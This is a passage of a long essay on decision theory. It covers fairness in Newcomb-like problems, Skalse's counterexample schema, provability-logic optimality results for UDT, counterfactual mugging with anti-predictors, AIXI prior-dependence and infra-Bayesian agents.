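CDT agents also lose money to blackmailers, but they can defend the loss by pointing to the options they had. Soares and Fallenstein describe a researcher who can release a virus that will cost her and the agent $150 million each unless the agent pays her $100 million. She releases it only if she is confident that the agent would pay, so an agent that would refuse never faces the threat. A CDT agent pays, and it can truthfully say that losing $100 million was the best result available once the virus was out.

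This defence is harder to maintain in a variant called Retro Blackmail. The researcher already has a copy of the agent's original code, but the agent can still rewrite itself before she decides whether to release the virus. If it rewrote itself to refuse, she would foresee this from the original code and leave it alone. A CDT agent doesn't rewrite itself, because it thinks its decision has no effect on what she infers from her copy. If it is convinced the threat is coming anyway, rewriting seems to the agent to turn a loss of $100 million into one of $150 million, and Soares and Fallenstein calculate that it could be willing to pay $49 million to avoid rewriting itself. A defender of CDT can still say that rewriting would not have caused the researcher to act differently. But the agent had a chance to become the kind she leaves alone, so it is harder to say that the better outcome was available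 only to other agents.

### Lewis's standoff

Lewis didn't expect his answer to persuade one-boxers. He asked whether both sides must at least agree that a skilled predictor can reward irrationality, whatever rationality turns out to be, and concluded that one-boxers can consistently deny it.

His argument imagines that the predictor changes its policy and openly promises the million to players who make whichever choice is irrational under EDT. Let m₁ be the player's probability that the million is in the box if she takes one box, and m₂ the same probability if she takes both. Under EDT, one-boxing is better when m₁ − m₂ is more than 0.001. There are three possibilities:

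- One-boxing is irrational under EDT. The predictor then rewards one-boxers, so m₁ is close to 1 and m₂ is close to 0, which makes one-boxing the better choice.
- Two-boxing is irrational under EDT. The predictor then rewards two-boxers, so m₁ is close to 0 and m₂ is close to 1, which makes two-boxing the better choice.
- The two choices are equally good. The predictor then never leaves a million, so m₁ and m₂ are both 0, and two-boxing is better by $1,000.

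Each possibility contradicts itself, so no such predictor can exist. If the player is convinced that a choice will bring the million, that choice is rational under EDT, so a predictor could reward EDT-irrational choices only by surprise. By contrast, a predictor can openly reward choices that are irrational under CDT, as Newcomb's predictor does.

Someone might object that an EDT player can be certain that she will choose rationally, in which case she would take both boxes and give one-boxing a probability of zero, leaving m₁ undefined. Lewis replies that a player who is already certain of her choice is no longer deliberating. He calls the result a standoff, in which two-boxers can keep saying that the predictor rewards irrationality and one-boxers can keep denying it.

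Lewis's proof protects EDT only from predictors who base the reward for a choice on what EDT says about that same choice. A predictor could still openly give a million to everybody who does not follow EDT. An EDT player who knew which theory she followed would know she was excluded, and neither choice would give her evidence otherwise.

### Problems that name a theory

*Problematic Problems for TDT*, a 2012 post by drnickbone on the forum LessWrong, gives an openly rigged example named Discrimination. The open box holds $1,000. The closed box is empty if the predictor detects that the player follows timeless decision theory (TDT), the forerunner of FDT, and otherwise holds $1,000,000. A TDT player can therefore win at most $1,000, while anyone else can win $1,001,000 by taking both boxes.

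We can't judge how well TDT players choose from Discrimination, because no choice would win them the million. Eliezer Yudkowsky, who proposed TDT, wanted to exclude such problems. As one commenter on the post summarizes his test, a problem is fair if the result depends on a player's acts and on forecasts of those acts, but not on what kind of player she is.

The version in Yudkowsky and Soares requires that the player's beliefs be accurate and that the outcome depend only on her behaviour "in the dilemma at hand". The second requirement rules out a mind reader who pays people for what they would do in some other problem, such as one who gives a million dollars to anyone who would two-box in Newcomb's problem. Newcomb's problem itself meets this requirement because the predictor responds only to the choice it foresees.

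Yudkowsky and Soares also object that Gibbard and Harper's answer needs independent support. Always choosing the alphabetically first option is terrible advice in most situations, so we can dismiss that rule's success with a predictor who happens to like it. They think EDT's failure in the smoking lesion problem similarly gives a two-boxer some reason to dismiss its success in Newcomb's problem. FDT players smoke, however, and a critic who simply says that Newcomb's problem rewards their irrationality assumes what she needs to prove. This is a good reply, but one-boxers likewise need some reason besides the winnings themselves to think that winnings in this problem measure rationality.

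### Simulating somebody else

The drnickbone post then describes problems that seem to pass Yudkowsky's test but in which TDT players still do worse than others. In one, the predictor announces that it has simulated a TDT player facing this same problem. It put $1 million in the closed box if the simulated player took one box, and left the box empty if she took both. The open box holds $1,000.

A TDT player reasons that she and the simulated player run the same decision procedure. She gets $1,000,000 if that procedure takes one box and $1,000 if it takes both, so she takes one box. Anyone else can follow this reasoning, infer that the closed box is full, and take both boxes for $1,001,000. If the open box held just under $1,000,000, the others would win almost twice as much as the TDT player.

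In the post's ten-box problem, which is harsher, the player may take only one box. The predictor has worked out which box a simulated TDT player is least likely to take and put $1,000,000 in it, choosing the lowest-numbered box if there is a tie. If a TDT player favoured some boxes over others, her chance of taking the one with the prize would be below 0.1, so her best plan is to choose each box with probability 0.1. The prize then goes in box 1, and her expected winnings are $100,000. Everyone else can infer this, take box 1, and win $1,000,000. With *n* boxes, the TDT player's chance of winning is 1/*n*.

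As worded, both problems lead to a regress if the predictor is always truthful and gives the simulated player the same announcement, because each simulation must then follow an earlier one. The predictor can avoid this by saying, "Either I have already simulated a TDT player facing this problem, or you are that simulation." A CDT player can't learn from this announcement that she is real, but she can work it out if she knows her own theory, since the simulated player follows TDT.

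That last fact also explains why some commenters saw these problems as Discrimination in disguise. A CDT player knows that she is not the simulation and can treat the contents of the box as fixed. A TDT player cannot, and this difference comes from the theory she follows, not from anything she does. To see how much depends on the choice of simulated player, suppose that the predictor instead simulates a CDT player, or whoever is actually playing:

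| Whom the predictor simulates | TDT player wins | CDT player wins |
|---|---|---|
| A TDT player | $1,000,000 | $1,001,000 |
| A CDT player | $1,000 | $1,000 |
| The actual player | $1,000,000 | $1,000 |

The last row is Newcomb's problem with a perfect predictor. In the middle row, the simulated CDT player takes both boxes, so the closed box is empty and everyone else should take both too. The CDT player does better in the first row only because the predictor simulates a TDT player instead of her.

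Yudkowsky and Soares mention a similar difficulty in a footnote. Suppose someone keeps a copy of an FDT player and punishes anyone who acts as the copy does. FDT players always lose this game, and CDT players might win it. They suggest instead comparing FDT players in this game with CDT players in a game that punishes anyone who acts like a CDT player. That comparison is reasonable, and in the table it would set the TDT player's $1,000,000 in the first row against the CDT player's $1,000 in the second. But Yudkowsky and Soares say they don't know a principled way to convert every problem that is unfair to one theory into a matching problem for another.

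A TDT player might try to get around this by differing slightly from the simulation. One commenter imagines two TDT programs that are identical except for a code comment, which is "Alice" in one and "Bob" in the other. If the predictor reveals that it simulated Alice, Bob can infer that he is not the simulation. Alice one-boxes, and Bob takes both boxes and wins $1,001,000.

Programs that treat such trivial differences as important might stop cooperating in a prisoner's dilemma, where TDT is supposed to make near-copies cooperate. The commenter thinks this need not happen. In a prisoner's dilemma, Alice and Bob each see a near-copy of themselves, so their situations match. In the simulation problem, Bob is looking at Alice, but the simulated Alice is looking at an exact copy of herself, so Bob has a reason to act differently in the two problems. This doesn't solve the problem for TDT in general,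 because the predictor can always simulate Bob instead, and then Bob wins less than Alice.

A variant that another commenter describes removes the clue about who is real. The predictor tosses a fair coin and simulates a CDT player if it lands heads and a TDT player if it lands tails, without revealing the result. As before, it fills the closed box only if the simulated player takes one box. Suppose that everybody who follows the same theory makes the same choice. The expected winnings of each player are:

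| | CDT players take one box | CDT players take both |
|---|---|---|
| TDT players take one box | TDT $1,000,000, CDT $1,000,000 | TDT $500,000, CDT $501,000 |
| TDT players take both | TDT $501,000, CDT $500,000 | TDT $1,000, CDT $1,000 |

TDT players take one box and CDT players take both, so the result is the top right cell, where CDT players are $1,000 richer. But whatever the CDT players do, TDT players earn $499,000 more by taking one box than by taking both. The CDT players get $501,000 only because the TDT players take one box, and the CDT players would get more if they took one box too. A commenter therefore distinguishes winning as much as possible from winning more than any other possible player. TDT players win as much as possible here, and it would be a mistake for them to copy the CDT players, even though the CDT players earn more.

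### Skalse's schema

Skalse (2021), in *A General Counterexample to Any Decision Theory and Some Responses*, builds a problem of this kind for any theory, without a simulation or a prediction. Call the theory XDT. The argument begins with three assumptions:

- Anyone who follows XDT does at least as well as anyone else in every fair problem.
- XDT always permits at least one option.
- The following problem, DP(XDT), is fair.

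In DP(XDT), the player may take either of two boxes but not both. One is transparent and holds $1,000. The other is opaque. It is empty if XDT permits taking it in this problem, and otherwise it holds $2,000. The player knows the rule. There are three things XDT could permit:

| XDT permits | Opaque box holds | XDT player gets | A rival can get |
|---|---|---|---|
| Only the transparent box | $2,000 | $1,000 | $2,000, by taking the opaque box |
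| Only the opaque box | $0 | $0 | $1,000, by taking the transparent box |
| Either box | $0 | $1,000 or $0 | $1,000, by taking the transparent box |

Let YDT be a theory that recommends the rival's choice in whichever row applies. In the first two rows, a YDT player gets $1,000 more than an XDT player. In the last row, she gets at least as much and possibly more. An XDT player could happen to take the transparent box and get the same amount, but XDT doesn't guarantee this. One could refine XDT by adding an instruction for this problem, but a similar problem could then be constructed for the refined theory. The assumptions are therefore inconsistent, and Skalse concludes that there seems to be no theory that is unbeaten in every fair problem.

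DP(XDT) is harder to dismiss than Discrimination. Whoever sets it up doesn't need to know which theory the player follows, and the payoff depends only on which box she takes. Every player finds the same amounts in the same boxes, so an XDT player can't complain, as two-boxers do in Newcomb's problem, that her rivals had better opportunities. Nobody has to predict her choice, only to compute what XDT permits, which must be possible if people can use XDT.

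One of the three responses Skalse discusses is to call DP(XDT) unfair. That requires a principle that excludes DP(XDT), and the obvious one, that payoffs should depend only on acts, does not exclude it.

Another response is that XDT and YDT players do not face the same problem. Skalse distinguishes three ways in which two players' situations might be equivalent. They are physically equivalent if the same acts have the same consequences, experientially equivalent if the players have observed the same things, and epistemically equivalent if the players assign the same probability to every proposition. In DP(XDT), a player who knows that she follows XDT has to treat taking the opaque box as evidence that XDT permits it and that the box is empty, while a YDT player does not. Their situations are therefore physically and experientially equivalent, but not epistemically equivalent.

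If theories can be compared only when their players are epistemically equivalent, DP(XDT) no longer shows that YDT beats XDT. But this requirement would also rule out many comparisons in Newcomb's problem. An EDT player and a CDT player who know their own theories can each infer what they will do and therefore what is probably in the closed box. Their beliefs differ, so the EDT player's larger winnings would not count against CDT. One-boxers who rely on the argument from winnings therefore can't use this requirement to protect their own theory.

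The remaining response is that XDT can be right even though YDT earns more. If XDT permits only the transparent box, its followers get $1,000, and if it permitted the opaque box, they might get nothing, so the transparent box is the best choice XDT can recommend to them. Skalse finds this plausible but points out the awkward consequence that the rational choice in one situation would depend on which theory the player follows, since we would hardly say that a YDT player is wrong to take $2,000. Skalse suspects that this response is equivalent to saying that the players face different problems.

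The consequence seems less strange for a theory such as FDT, whose players choose the output of their whole decision procedure. An FDT player in DP(FDT) knows that if her procedure permitted taking the opaque box, the box would be empty, so no output of FDT gets her $2,000. A YDT player can take the opaque box without changing what FDT permits, so she has an option that the FDT player lacks, in FDT's sense of "option". Defenders of CDT will point out that the opaque box is full and that the FDT player could simply pick it up, which is the same disagreement they have with defenders of FDT about Newcomb's problem.

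CDT has a different difficulty with the schema. Let *p* be the player's probability that the opaque box is full. Under CDT, the opaque box is worth $2,000 × *p* and the transparent box $1,000. If *p* is below 0.5, CDT permits only the transparent box, so the opaque box is certainly full. If *p* is 0.5 or more, CDT permits the opaque box, so it is certainly empty. No value of *p* is accurate for a player who can work this out. To remedy this, Skalse builds the player's prior probabilities into the problem, so that the contents of the box depend on what CDT permits a player with those beliefs to do. The contents are then definite, but the CDT player is still mistaken about them. Her low winnings may result from her mistaken beliefs, and the problem fails Yudkowsky and Soares's requirement that beliefs be accurate.

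### Fairness as a mathematical condition

A precise definition of fairness compares players by their behaviour alone. A problem is fair if any two players who behave the same way get the same outcome, however they reached their decisions. When there is a single choice and nothing to observe beforehand, the definition means that there is a function f that assigns one outcome to each act. If a perfect predictor runs the player's program to fill the closed box, the function for Newcomb's problem is:

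f(one box) = $1,000,000

f(both boxes) = $1,000

Discrimination has no such function, because a TDT player and a CDT player who both take two boxes get different amounts. If the player sees something before choosing, such as an open box or a blackmailer's letter, f must assign an outcome to each complete plan for responding to what she might see. The four types of player in the open-box version of Newcomb's problem correspond to four such plans, and that version is fair once the predictor's rule is clear.

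This definition favours one-boxers. If f is the whole description of the problem, one-boxing has the better outcome. The description leaves out the possibility of taking both boxes when the closed box is full, which the dominance argument relies on. A two-boxer can agree that Newcomb's problem meets the definition but deny that the rational act is always the one with the best value of f.

The definition also fails for any predictor that makes mistakes. At R = 0.9, two players who take one box can leave with different amounts if the predictor was right about only one of them. The natural correction is to require that *expected* winnings depend only on behaviour. Neal's condition that the accuracy is R for each choice, given everything the player knows, ensures this. Cassandra's game with the philosophy student fails the corrected test because the forecast depended on the student's subject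 rather than her choice.

Drnickbone's simulation problem meets even the strict definition, which excludes only problems whose payoffs depend on how the *actual* player reasons. The simulated TDT player takes one box, so the closed box is full, and f(one box) = $1,000,000 and f(both boxes) = $1,001,000. These values depend on what TDT recommends. They are fixed for anyone else, but a TDT player who treated them as fixed and took both boxes would be following a procedure that leaves the closed box empty.

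Mathematicians have proved a general version of this result in provability logic, a formal language for reasoning about what a system of axioms can prove. They represent a player by formulas that state which act she takes, and a problem by formulas that state which outcome occurs. A theory may refer to the problem only through what is provable about it, so the worry about an endless series of simulations doesn't arise. By a fixed-point theorem, every theory in this framework has exactly one recommendation in every problem, even if the problem refers to the theory.

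Given at least two acts and two outcomes, one can construct an "evil" problem for any theory T. Anyone who does what T recommends gets the second-best outcome, and anyone who does something else, including on another theory's advice, gets the best. T's recommendation is the same whichever theory the player uses, so payoffs depend only on the player's act and the problem is fair by the definition. The construction is a diagonal argument, like the one against a predictor who must announce its forecast to a contrarian.

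The same framework also gives a positive result about updateless decision theory (UDT), a relative of FDT that chooses updateless policies. In this setting, a UDT player goes through the possible outcomes from best to worst. For each one, she looks for a proof that some act of hers leads to it, and she takes the first act for which she finds one. For any provably fair problem, if we add a suitable finite set of true axioms to her proof system, she gets the best outcome that any player could get.

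The simplest way to do this is to add the values of f themselves. The player can then prove that the best act leads to the best outcome. She also can't find a proof that some act would do even better. If she did, she would take that act, and because the axioms are true and so is everything she proves from them, she would get an outcome that no player can get. She avoids the trap of the five-and-ten problem because she acts only on a proof about the act she is going to take, whereas the program there acted on a proof about the bill it left behind.

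*Improving the modal UDT optimality result* shows how to avoid adding the answer to each problem as an axiom, which may seem like cheating. A strong enough axiom about consistency, roughly that the system does not prove contradictions, can replace these special axioms. The player then has to work out f for herself.

These results are compatible because the added axioms change the theory. For each fair problem, some version of UDT does as well as possible, but each version falls short on some evil problem, where a version with stronger axioms can do better. The losing version cannot prove what it will do in that problem. If that is why it loses, the evil problems partly measure how much a player can prove, and her lower winnings need not be due to a bad rule for choosing.

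### What follows if no theory wins everywhere

Yudkowsky and Soares accept that no theory beats every other in all problems, since somebody can always punish people for the theory they use. They hope that one theory might match or outperform all its rivals in fair problems, if someone can define fairness well enough. The evil problems show that defining it in terms of behaviour is not good enough. Anyone who claims that FDT is the best theory for fair problems has to use a narrower definition, and should justify it by more than the fact that it excludes the problems FDT players lose.

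Some theories can still be better than others, despite this result. Suppose that YDT gives the same advice as XDT except in DP(XDT), where it recommends the rival's choice. In every other fair problem, players who follow the two theories make the same choices and get the same outcomes, so YDT is never worse than XDT and is better in DP(XDT). YDT has its own problem, DP(YDT), where a further theory can improve on it, and so on without end. This doesn't prevent us from ranking theories, just as the lack of a largest whole number doesn't prevent 100 from being larger than 5. A theory that recommended taking $5 instead of $10 in an ordinary choice would be worse than its rivals, even though every theory has evil problems.

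Earning less than a rival in one of these problems also does not show that a player has thrown money away. Caspar Oesterheld and Vincent Conitzer draw this distinction in their argument against CDT, which relies on offers that a CDT player accepts even though she is free to refuse and loses money on average by accepting. Two-boxers in Newcomb's problem never lose money in this sense, because they always leave with at least $1,000. Adding an entrance fee to Skalse's problem illustrates the difference. Suppose that playing DP(XDT) costs $1,500 and that XDT permits only the transparent box. A YDT player pays the fee, takes $2,000 and makes a profit of $500. An XDT player who can foresee her own choice knows that she would lose $500, so she stays away and loses nothing. If XDT required her to pay anyway, that would be a more serious fault than earning less than a YDT player, because she could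 have done better herself by refusing.

Restricting attention to fair problems also has a drawback, since people often respond to how others make decisions. Soares and Fallenstein describe a game in which a human and a UDT agent each write down a whole number from 0 to 10. Each gets that many dollars if the numbers add up to 10 or less, and otherwise both get nothing. The human has heard that UDT agents are excellent predictors, so she writes 9 and expects the agent to foresee this and write 1. It does, so she gets $9 and the agent gets $1. She might have written 5 against an opponent without that reputation, even if it would have behaved the same way. The game is therefore unfair to the UDT agent under the definition in terms of behaviour, but negotiators with known reputations face similar situations.

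Someone choosing a theory to live by, or to build into a machine, therefore has reason to care about unfair problems in proportion to how likely they are. She would need a prior over possible problems, including those in which the predictor rewards one-boxing, simulates somebody else, or dislikes her theory.

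## The predictor who rewards the opposite choice

A prior over possible problems can determine the answer even in a case with one coin toss and one request for money. *Counterfactual Mugging* (Nesov 2009) describes an honest predictor, Omega, that tells a player it has just tossed a fair coin. The coin came up tails, and Omega asks her for $100. If the coin had come up heads, Omega would have given her $10,000, but only if Omega had predicted that she would pay the $100 on tails. She will never meet Omega again, and nothing else depends on her answer.

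Before the toss, the two policies are worth:

Paying: 0.5 × $10,000 − 0.5 × $100 = $4,950

Refusing: $0

Before the coin toss, she would gladly sign a contract that fined her $1,000 for refusing to pay. But she hears about the game only after the coin has landed, when paying costs her $100 and gains her nothing. Nesov also stipulates that the coin lands the same way in nearly every branch of a quantum universe, so she can't be paying to benefit her counterparts in other branches.

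LessWrong Wiki's *Counterfactual mugging* lists what the rival theories recommend. Under CDT and EDT, the player refuses to pay on tails because paying would neither cause a gain nor be evidence of one. Under UDT, she pays because she chooses one policy for both results of the toss. Yudkowsky has argued that she should also pay if the game recurs, since paying now improves her chance of the prize next time. CDT also seems to recommend paying in that version.

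The story is consistent because Omega asks for the money on tails whatever it has forecast, so payers and refusers can both receive the request. But it omits the requirement, pointed out in a comment on *Counterfactual Mugging*, that Omega decide to offer the deal without relying on advance knowledge of the coin. Suppose Omega foresees the toss and would have offered the deal on heads only with probability h. Paying is then worth $5,000 × h − $50, which is positive only if h is above 0.01. If Omega makes the offer only when it foresees tails, it collects $100 from every payer and never awards a prize.

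### An equal and opposite predictor

Suppose there is also an anti-predictor, which tosses a coin too and on heads gives $10,000 to anyone who would have *refused* Omega. It never asks for money. Let p be the player's prior probability of meeting the usual predictor and q her prior probability of meeting the anti-predictor. Before anything happens, her two policies are worth:

| | If she meets the usual predictor | If she meets the anti-predictor | Overall |
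|---|---|---|---|
| Pay when asked | $4,950 | $0 | $4,950 × p |
| Refuse when asked | $0 | $5,000 | $5,000 × q |

She should adopt the policy of paying only if p/q is above 5,000/4,950, or about 1.01, however small p and q are. If each is one in a billion, refusing is still better, though only by a tiny fraction of a cent.

The idea comes from a commenter named Caspian, who replied to Nesov with an anti-predictor called No-mega. It tosses no coin and pays every refuser, so refusing is worth $10,000 × q and the ratio has to exceed 2.02. In another commenter's "counter-counterfactual mugging", Omega scans the player's brain, gives her $1 million if she has not committed to paying in the original game, and empties her bank account if she has. Even if she ignores her savings, she should commit only if the original game is more than 202 times as likely as this one. This predictor punishes a commitment,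 so it comes close to the problems that single out a theory. But one could easily change it to respond only to what she would do when asked, and the arithmetic would be the same.

Yudkowsky replied to Caspian that he would have no reason to refuse Omega unless he knew about No-mega. He would win the $10,000 if No-mega predicted what he would do knowing about it, and lose if it predicted what he would do without knowing about it. The open-box version of Newcomb's problem has a similar ambiguity. Whether an anti-predictor threatens a given policy is unclear until someone specifies which response it predicts.

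### After the player has met Omega

One natural reply is that the player has now met Omega, so she can forget about No-mega. This is right for a player who updates on what she sees, but then she should also update on the coin. Her answer depends on which facts she sets aside when she evaluates her policy:

| What she takes as known | Value of paying | Value of refusing |
|---|---|---|
| Omega is real and the coin landed tails | −$100 | $0 |
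| Omega is real | $4,950 | $0 |
| Neither | $4,950 × p | $5,000 × q |

A player who follows CDT or EDT uses the first row. The usual argument for paying uses the second, but an updateless player is supposed to use the third. *Does UDT really get counter-factually mugged?*, a question on the forum LessWrong, presents this as a dilemma. If the player updates on meeting Omega, it is unclear why she shouldn't also update on the result of the toss. If she doesn't update, the best policy is whichever one her original prior favours. Since she learned about Omega and the coin at the same moment, she may never have been in the position that the second row describes.

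Some commenters defend the second row by pointing out that an updateless player can still act differently in different circumstances, since a policy can include "pay if Omega asks". They add that meeting Omega is much more likely than meeting Omega while No-mega also watches. But the anti-predictor doesn't have to be present at the same time. In Caspian's story it appears instead of Omega and rewards the player for what she would have done.

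A better defence is that a thought experiment may stipulate its own prior. According to one reply to the LessWrong question, such cases test particular features of a theory, and people who discuss them agree to disregard other situations. If a broad prior favoured anti-predictors, the right response would be to rewrite the thought experiment. On this view, q is zero by stipulation, and counterfactual mugging is a sound test of whether a theory lets a player act for the sake of a branch that she knows did not happen. But the result doesn't settle what someone with a different prior should do. According to another reply, real players with broad priors should pay because muggers are likelier than anti-muggers, which is a claim about p and q.

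A later variant, the Counterfactual Prisoner's Dilemma, strengthens the case for paying but does not remove this need. Omega asks for $100 whichever way the coin lands, then pays $10,000 if it predicts that the player would also have paid had the coin landed the other way. Someone who pays in both cases always leaves with $9,900, and someone who refuses in both always leaves with nothing, so the payer no longer has to lose money on one side of the coin to gain on the other. But an anti-predictor could still give $10,000 to everyone who would refuse, and paying would again be the better policy only if p/q were above 1.01.

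### Newcomb's problem with an anti-predictor

In the corresponding version of Newcomb's problem, the anti-predictor puts the million in the closed box if it forecasts *two-boxing*. Suppose that both kinds of predictor are right with probability R = 0.9, and let c be the player's credence that hers is the usual kind. If she takes one box, the probability that it is full is

0.9c + 0.1(1 − c) = 0.1 + 0.8c

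If she takes both boxes, the probability that the opaque box contains the million is 0.9 − 0.8c. This is equivalent to facing a usual predictor with accuracy 0.1 + 0.8c. Under EDT she one-boxes only if that accuracy exceeds 0.5005, so c must be above about 0.5006.

| Credence that the predictor is the usual kind | Effective accuracy | EDT value of one-boxing | EDT value of two-boxing |
|---|---|---|---|
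| 1 | 0.9 | $900,000 | $101,000 |
| 0.75 | 0.7 | $700,000 | $301,000 |
| 0.5 | 0.5 | $500,000 | $501,000 |
| 0 | 0.1 | $100,000 | $901,000 |

Under CDT, two-boxing is worth $1,000 more than one-boxing for every value of c. If the agent is certain to face the anti-predictor, EDT and CDT both favor two-boxing, and two-boxers leave with $801,000 more on average than one-boxers. The "why aren't you rich?" argument, usually made against two-boxers, could then be made against one-boxers.

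This doesn't make Newcomb's problem incomplete, because its description specifies which rule the predictor follows, and Neal's conditions require the player to believe the description. For an EDT player who believes it, c = 1. She needs a credence about the predictor she faces, but no view about which other predictors she might have met.

An updateless player does need such a view. The mind reader gives a million dollars to anyone who would two-box in Newcomb's problem. Let x be the player's prior probability of facing Newcomb's problem with R = 0.9, and y her prior probability of meeting this mind reader, assumed to be perfect. Being a one-boxer earns her $799,000 more on average in the first case and $1,000,000 less in the second, so one-boxing is the better policy only if x/y is above about 1.25.

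Yudkowsky and Soares's fairness requirement, that only behaviour within the dilemma should count, rules out the mind reader and seems to rule out the anti-predictor in counterfactual mugging too. But Caspian also imagined a magic box from which either No-mega or Omega emerges, with the probability of No-mega written on the lid. The player sees the number and may commit herself before opening the box. Both predictors now belong to one dilemma, and her outcome depends only on her policy within it. By the original sums, she should commit to paying if the number is below about 0.33. So whether an anti-predictor is unfair can depend on what the problem includes, and the fairness requirement alone doesn't justify leaving anti-predictors out of a prior.

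### What could make one predictor likelier

The objection resembles a reply to Pascal's wager. Blaise Pascal argued in the seventeenth century that you should believe in God, because belief brings infinite happiness if God exists and loses you little if he doesn't. Critics answer that there might be a different god, who rewards unbelievers or punishes Pascal's kind of faith. If both prizes are infinite, then on ordinary arithmetic the expected values of belief and unbelief are both infinite, even if one god is a thousand times more likely than the other. The prizes in counterfactual mugging and Newcomb's problem are finite, so a small difference in likelihood is enough to settle the choice. The anti-predictor is therefore a weaker objection to paying than the many gods are to the wager, though it gets stronger if the agent's prior lets anti-predictors offer ever larger prizes without becoming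 less likely.

One commenter on Nesov's post felt that introducing No-mega was "Just Cheating", but admitted having no formal way to tell legitimate problems from illegitimate ones. A player can still have reasons to think one kind of predictor is more likely.

The simplest reason is that the player may have evidence about which predictor she faces. Suppose she starts with c = 0.5 and watches a single earlier player take one box and find the million. That outcome is nine times as likely with the usual predictor as with the anti-predictor, so her credence rises to 0.9, well above the threshold. An updateless player can use such records too. She can adopt a policy of one-boxing if she has seen one-boxers get the million, because most of the prior probability of seeing that comes from worlds with the usual predictor. Evidence helps less against an anti-predictor who privately rewards people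 for what they would have done in a situation that never arose, because nobody sees those rewards or what they were for.

Simplicity may also help, since a common way to build a broad prior is to halve an environment's weight for each extra binary digit in its description. No-mega's rule mentions a request that Omega would have made, so it probably takes longer to state than Omega's. One extra digit would make p/q equal to 2, which is enough if the anti-predictor tosses a coin. Simplicity doesn't help in Newcomb's problem, where "fill the box if you forecast one-boxing" and "fill the box if you forecast two-boxing" are equally long. Description length also depends on the language used, so a player has to choose a language before appealing to simplicity.

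Real people's motives are a better guide. Someone who lends money has reason to favour borrowers who will repay and no reason to favour those who won't. A commenter offers an everyday version of counterfactual mugging. A company is selling the last two tickets in a lottery with a $10,000 prize, at $100 each, while you are out. Your neighbour Bob buys one for you, picks the losing ticket, and asks you for his $100. The ticket had an expected value of $5,000 when he bought it, and most people who replied thought you should pay. Bob would hardly do this only for neighbours he expected not to repay him. But others replied that the case differs from counterfactual mugging, because you have a continuing friendship with Bob and he might have given the winnings even to a neighbour who wouldn't have paid. Those differences give you ordinary reasons to pay him.

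Omega has no such motive. It loses an average of $4,950 on each payer, and the anti-predictor loses an average of $5,000 on each refuser. Motives also don't always favour people who pay. In Soares and Fallenstein's blackmail case, the researcher with the virus threatens only agents she expects to give in. Motives therefore justify a prior for particular kinds of dealing, such as loans and threats, but do little to justify one for the strange predictors in the thought experiments.

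### No policy is best in every environment

Anti-predictors exist for every policy, not just for paying and one-boxing. In *Bad Universal Priors and Notions of Optimality*, Leike and Hutter (2015) study AIXI, an idealized agent that gives every computable environment some prior probability and takes the actions with the highest expected reward. They prove that every policy is Pareto optimal in the class of all computable environments, meaning that no other policy does at least as well in every environment and better in at least one. Whenever a rival policy does better in one environment, one can build another that looks the same until the two policies first choose differently, and then rewards the original policy's choice instead.

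Leike and Hutter also show that a suitable prior can make almost any behaviour optimal for the agent. Rewards in their model lie between 0 and 1. Take any computable policy, and an environment that behaves normally while the agent follows the policy but gives it zero reward for ever once it deviates. Suppose the agent's prior makes this environment ten times as likely as the ordinary mixture of possibilities. The agent can then expect at most 1/11, or about 0.09, from deviating, so it will follow the policy whenever it expects more than that from doing so. Because it never deviates, it never learns that the punishment is imaginary, and the evidence it collects leaves the prior's influence intact.

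In pure prediction with a broad prior over computable sequences, changing the language used to measure simplicity changes the number of wrong predictions by at most a constant. Leike and Hutter find no such guarantee for choices. A standard measure of intelligence adds up an agent's rewards across environments, weighting each environment by a prior. The same agent can score close to the minimum if the measure uses a different prior.

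Whether a decision theory "wins" therefore depends on how environments are weighted. Sjölander makes the weighting explicit by measuring how well off a given population would be if an intervention, such as an education programme, made everyone in it follow the same theory. One-boxers would end up richer than two-boxers in a population that mostly meets usual predictors, and poorer in one that mostly meets anti-predictors. People who disagree about the exact mix of predictors can still agree on the policy, as long as their estimates fall on the same side of the point where the two theories do equally well.

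### Choosing by the worst case

Infra-Bayesianism is a framework for players who can't justify any prior. It separates uncertainty they can express in probabilities from "Knightian" uncertainty, where they have no grounds for a probability. The player considers a set of possible environments and picks the policy with the best worst case across them.

Aryal, Banerjee and colleagues (2026), in *Infra-Bayesian Reinforcement Learning Agents Outperform Classical RL For Worst-Case Robustness*, built a small program of this kind. In one test it chooses between two slot machines. The first pays out with a probability between 0.3 and 0.7 and the second with a probability between 0.4 and 0.8, and either probability may change at every step. Even if the first machine has been paying more, the program always plays the second, which guarantees it at least 0.4 per step on average. An ordinary Bayesian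 program needs a prior over the possible probabilities before it can choose. Aryal and colleagues acknowledge that a uniform prior would lead it to the same machine.

They also gave their program Newcomb's problem with prizes of $1 and $10. It took one box whenever the predictor's accuracy was above 0.55, the same threshold as EDT's. But the program had complete information about the predictor's accuracy and rule, so this test involved no Knightian uncertainty. The result changes if the set of possible environments includes an anti-predictor. With the standard prizes, R = 0.9 and a player who does not assign probabilities to the two kinds of predictor, one-boxing is worth $100,000 in its worst case and two-boxing $101,000. Her best policy is to toss a coin. In the model that Aryal and colleagues use, a predictor with this accuracy forecasts one-boxing half the time for such a player. The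 box is then full with probability 0.5 whichever predictor filled it, and she expects $500,500.

That guarantee gives up a lot of money for someone who has a good idea of what she is facing. With a credence of 0.9 in the usual predictor, one-boxing is worth $820,000. Another experiment by Aryal and colleagues measures the same kind of loss. There are again two machines, and in some worlds the better one is also a trap that occasionally loses the player 1,000. Both programs learn which machine pays more, but the infra-Bayesian one does not assign a probability to being in a world with a trap. The table gives each program's median regret, which is how far it fell short of a player who knew the truth.

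| Share of worlds with a trap | Program | Median regret | Runs with a catastrophe |
|---|---|---|---|
| 99% | Infra-Bayesian | 9.6 | 4% |
| 99% | Bayesian, expects 99% | 9.6 | 4% |
| 99% | Bayesian, expects 1% | 609.6 | 65% |
| 1% | Infra-Bayesian | 39.6 | 0% |
| 1% | Bayesian, expects 1% | 0.4 | 1.5% |

The infra-Bayesian program avoids the disaster a badly mistaken prior causes, but it does no better than a Bayesian program with an accurate prior. Where traps are rare, its regret is about a hundred times as large.

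Infra-Bayesianism can also justify paying in counterfactual mugging. When an observation rules out part of the future, the player keeps the value her policy would have had there as a fixed amount. After tails, a payer still counts the 0.5 × $10,000 from heads, so paying is worth $4,950 to her and refusing is worth nothing. If her set includes both a predictor who rewards paying and one who rewards refusing, always paying and always refusing each earn nothing in the worst case. If the predictors reward her in proportion to her probability of making the choice they favor, her best policy is to pay with probability 0.5025, which has an expected value of about $2,487 against either predictor.

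She still has to decide which environments belong in the set. If she includes every possible environment, one of them gives her nothing no matter what she does, so all her policies have the same worst case. If she includes an environment where a swindler asks for $100 and would never have given anyone $10,000, paying loses money in the worst case, so she refuses.

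## Predictors that could actually be built

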